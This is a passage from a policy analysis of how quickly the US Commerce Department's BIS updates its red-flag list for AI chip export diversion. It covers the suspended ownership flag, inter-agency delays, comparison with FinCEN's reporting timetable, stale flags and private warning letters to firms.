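A long interval between a warning and a rule can be useful. It gives BIS time to learn whether a flag works, and a badly drafted binding rule can do more harm than a vague warning. But it is hard to see what BIS learned from the cloud flag. Sellers did not have to report how often customers triggered it, and the remote-access rule uses a computing threshold that was never tested under the flag.

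### The ownership flag

Flag 29 came with the affiliates rule of September 2025, which extended restrictions on listed parties to foreign companies at least half owned by them. The stakes of several listed parties could be added together to reach half. A company could therefore need a license to sell to a business that was not on any government list.

The flag applies when a seller knows that a foreign party to a sale has an owner on the Entity List or on a separate list of military end users. The seller must then find out what percentage the listed owners hold. If it cannot, it needs a license wherever the restrictions on the owner would require one, unless a license exception is available. Most of BIS's flags let a seller proceed once it has a believable explanation, but this one does not.

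The rule took effect on September 29, 2025. Its suspension began on November 10 (Federal Register, 2025), so the flag applied for only six weeks. The White House had announced the suspension as part of a trade agreement in which China agreed to suspend new export controls of its own.

BIS scheduled the extension of the suspension for publication on November 9, 2026, the day the old suspension ended. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported the news on Saturday, November 7, so a firm that had prepared for the flag's return would have had a weekend to cancel its plans.

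The new suspension is also much shorter, lasting two months instead of a year. Its last day is slightly unclear because BIS's summary extends the suspension "through" January 10, 2027, but the paragraph on dates suspends the amendments "until" January 10. A seller planning to ship that day should have the ownership figures ready.

Flag 29 remained in the published list during the suspension, with a note at the end that it did not apply. Someone who copied the flags into a training manual but missed the note would teach staff a duty that BIS had suspended. Deleting the flag and the related ownership questions is a more dangerous mistake, because a compliance officer may have to restore both in January and will have lost information still needed for the headquarters check.

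### Why updates take so long

#### Investigations

Investigators often have the best information about new tactics, but publishing it can alert their suspects. If BIS had warned sellers in early 2025 about decoy servers in Southeast Asian data centers, anyone using such decoys would have learned that they no longer fooled inspectors.

The four prosecutions discussed earlier became public between August 2025 and March 2026, after BIS published its list for AI chip sellers. Prosecutors in New York brought charges about ten months after the main shipments they described. A list based only on public cases would therefore lag well behind the smugglers, even if BIS updated it the day each case was announced.

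Secrecy doesn't explain why BIS leaves lessons from public cases off the list. For example, BIS could add a flag for payments from China without revealing anything that prosecutors haven't already put in a press release.

#### Agencies that have to agree

Several departments have an interest in chip exports, and a document that needs all of them to agree can be delayed by the slowest. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the remote-access rule, which is a strange thing for an agency to stress about its own regulation. The reason isn't clear from the announcement. The other offices may have stepped in because BIS had been slow, or BIS may have disagreed with them and wanted the public to know who was responsible.

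Wiley called the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Any change in this area also had to deal with BIS's 2009 position that cloud computing was outside the EAR, and reversing or narrowing a legal opinion usually takes more discussion than adding a red flag to a list.

#### Changes of policy

The two newest flags in the numbered list both lost much of their effect soon after BIS added them. Flag 28 had been in place for four months when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and flag 29 was suspended after six weeks. A new administration disliked the AI Diffusion Rule, and the rule behind flag 29 became part of a trade deal. No one had published evidence that either flag failed to identify diverters.

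In May 2025, BIS promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not tell afterward which parts of the old rule were still valid, including parts that had only restated earlier BIS guidance.

The headquarters requirement is the clearest example of delay. Companies wondered whether it had disappeared along with the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS answered more than a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance is about a page long and leaves the requirement unchanged, so BIS could presumably have included the same clarification in its May 2025 announcement.

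The guidance also stated that, "until further notice", genuine data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had. They avoided an immediate shutdown, but this could change at any time, which makes a ten-year lease hard to plan.

#### Guidance or a formal rule

BIS can publish stand-alone guidance on its website whenever it is ready. To change the numbered list, it has to amend the EAR and publish the amendment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

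The formal route can be quick because the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS change its regulations without asking for comments first. BIS told firms to follow the eight new flags from December 2, 2024, three days before the rule appeared in the printed Federal Register. Firms had until December 31 to comply with many of the rule's other changes. BIS issued the rule while it was still working through comments on its 2023 chip rules.

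All four amendments to the list since 2022 were part of large rules that also changed license requirements, which may be another reason for delay. If a new flag can only be added in the next large rule, it may take a year to appear, even though it needs only a few lines of text. BIS avoided this with the May 2025 list by keeping it outside the EAR. But sellers now have to check one list in the regulations and another on BIS's website, and only the first has a public record of every amendment.

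### The timetable in finance

Section 6206 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires FinCEN's director to publish information about threat patterns and trends at least twice a year. Each publication must include typologies of emerging threats and, where appropriate, data that banks can use in their monitoring software. It should also show banks how investigators use their reports.

FinCEN does this mainly through its Financial Trend Analyses, such as the one on Russian export controls from September 2023. The law took effect on January 1, 2021. FinCEN published two analyses that year, on ransomware in October and wildlife trafficking in December. It published at least two in each following year through 2025, when it published four.

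Seven months passed between its September 2024 analysis of check fraud involving stolen mail and its April 2025 analysis of fentanyl trafficking. That gap would be too long if the deadline means every six months, but an ordinary reading of "twice a year" would require only two publications in a calendar year.

FinCEN has not published an analysis of AI chip diversion under this timetable. It can choose its subjects, which have included ransomware, elder fraud and Chinese money-laundering networks. The duty also covers trend information, not the alerts in which FinCEN usually publishes red flags and search terms. A bank can therefore receive a new FinCEN publication every few months that contains nothing new about chips.

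BIS has no equivalent deadline for its red flags. The Export Control Reform Act authorizes "apprising the public of changes in policy, regulations, and procedures", as BIS notes, but leaves the timing to the agency. Requiring BIS to publish new flags twice a year would probably be a mistake, because the agency would have to add something even when smugglers had not changed their methods. Requiring it to review the list once a year and explain which flags it had kept, changed or removed would better suit a small number of complicated cases.

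### What speed costs

A firm may need months to start using a new red flag properly, even though the text is short. Flag 24, for example, concerns a new customer whose managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. The seller first has to collect the names of the customer's managers and technical leaders, which its customer form may not include. It then needs a source that names the people who run each company on the Entity List, and someone who can decide whether two engineers who share a common name are the same person. Its software may also need a separate rule to treat existing customers' new orders differently from new customers' first orders.

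BIS required firms to heed that flag from the day the rule took effect. A large chip company could hold doubtful orders while its lawyers read the rule overnight. A distributor with one part-time compliance officer was more likely to learn of the rule from a newsletter a week later.

Repeated reversals make this worse. A firm that paid for detailed ownership data in October 2025 because of flag 29 found in November that BIS no longer required the percentages. The next time BIS adds a flag, the same firm may reasonably wait to see whether it lasts, which would be bad for BIS.

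#### Smugglers read the lists too

Smugglers also learn from a published flag what to change. Suppose they stop using a tactic six months after BIS lists it. If BIS takes 24 months to list the tactic, smugglers use it for 30 months, and sellers have the flag for the last six, or 20% of the time. If BIS takes six months, smugglers use the tactic for 12 months, and sellers have the flag for the last six, or 50% of the time.

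In this example, the flag is useful to sellers for six months either way. Faster updates shorten the period before the flag is issued, when smugglers can use the tactic without anyone looking for it. They also force smugglers to invent new tactics more often, which costs money and gives them more chances to make a mistake.

The six-month figure is hypothetical, and the real one will depend on the flag. A smuggler can replace a freight forwarder's address in an afternoon. Building a real data center with enough electricity takes much longer, so a flag based on whether one exists should stay useful for years. BIS risks less by publishing that kind of flag early.

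### Flags that nobody removes

Between the start of the chip controls and January 2026, BIS added 15 flags to its numbered list and removed none. The first 19 flags had the same wording in the November 2024 and January 2026 versions. The list still included a flag about a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers, and two flags concerned parts for military equipment and spacecraft.

Age alone is a poor reason to delete a flag. The bakery example is dated but easy to remember, and the same reasoning applies to a real estate company ordering AI servers. A seller of AI chips can skip the flags on military parts in seconds.

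Criticism of slow updates is stronger for flags that depend on abandoned rules. For most of the 18 months between BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and the rule's formal rescission, Supplement No. 3 listed flag 28 with no note that BIS had changed its policy. BIS also kept the foundry flag on chips with 50 billion transistors after explaining the flag's weaknesses and writing a more precise rule.

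Other flags become less useful over time. One of the May 2025 flags applies to customers that received no controlled AI chips before October 2022. Suppose a seller had 100 customers that month, all exempt from the flag because they had already received such chips, and has since gained 50 new customers a year and lost none. The flag would apply to a third of its customers after one year, two-thirds after four years, and 83% after ten. Even if the share of diverters among new customers never changes, a flag that applies to nearly everyone no longer helps a reviewer choose whom to check.

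BIS could prevent this with a moving date, such as by flagging customers who made no purchases more than three years before the order. That would test whether a customer is new, but the date would no longer be tied to the start of the controls, which gave the original date its meaning. BIS would have to decide whether the test or the tie to the controls matters more.

### Private letters and briefings

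The government can warn a company privately long before it can publish a list. In October 2024, news broke that a chip made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had turned up in a Huawei AI processor. According to a November Reuters report, the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter within about three weeks, restricting shipments to China of certain advanced chips used for AI. The public rule for all foundries followed in January 2025, almost three months after the news broke.

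The gap was longer with Megaspeed, which BIS put on the Entity List 18 months after Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records. A distributor that checked the list in the meantime would have found no match, and would have known about the investigation only if it had heard from the press or Nvidia.

Private warnings can also contain more detail. An official can tell a company which buyer to watch, describe a forged document, or answer questions that a published list leaves open. If the warning is wrong, fewer people will have treated an innocent customer as a smuggler. FinCEN holds similar conversations with banks and law enforcement through FinCEN Exchange, a program it started in 2017.

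Small firms are likely to be the last to hear from officials, who naturally start with the manufacturer whose chips they have found or the server maker with the largest orders. A company with a Washington office can also ask for a meeting, while a reseller with ten employees may not know whom to call. Powers observes that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry, which suggests that such a reseller's chances of hearing from officials are not improving.

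If a large server maker refuses a buyer after a private warning from BIS, the buyer can take its order to a reseller that got no letter. Without the knowledge a letter would have given it, the reseller may be in a better legal position than the server maker, and it is more likely to ship the servers.
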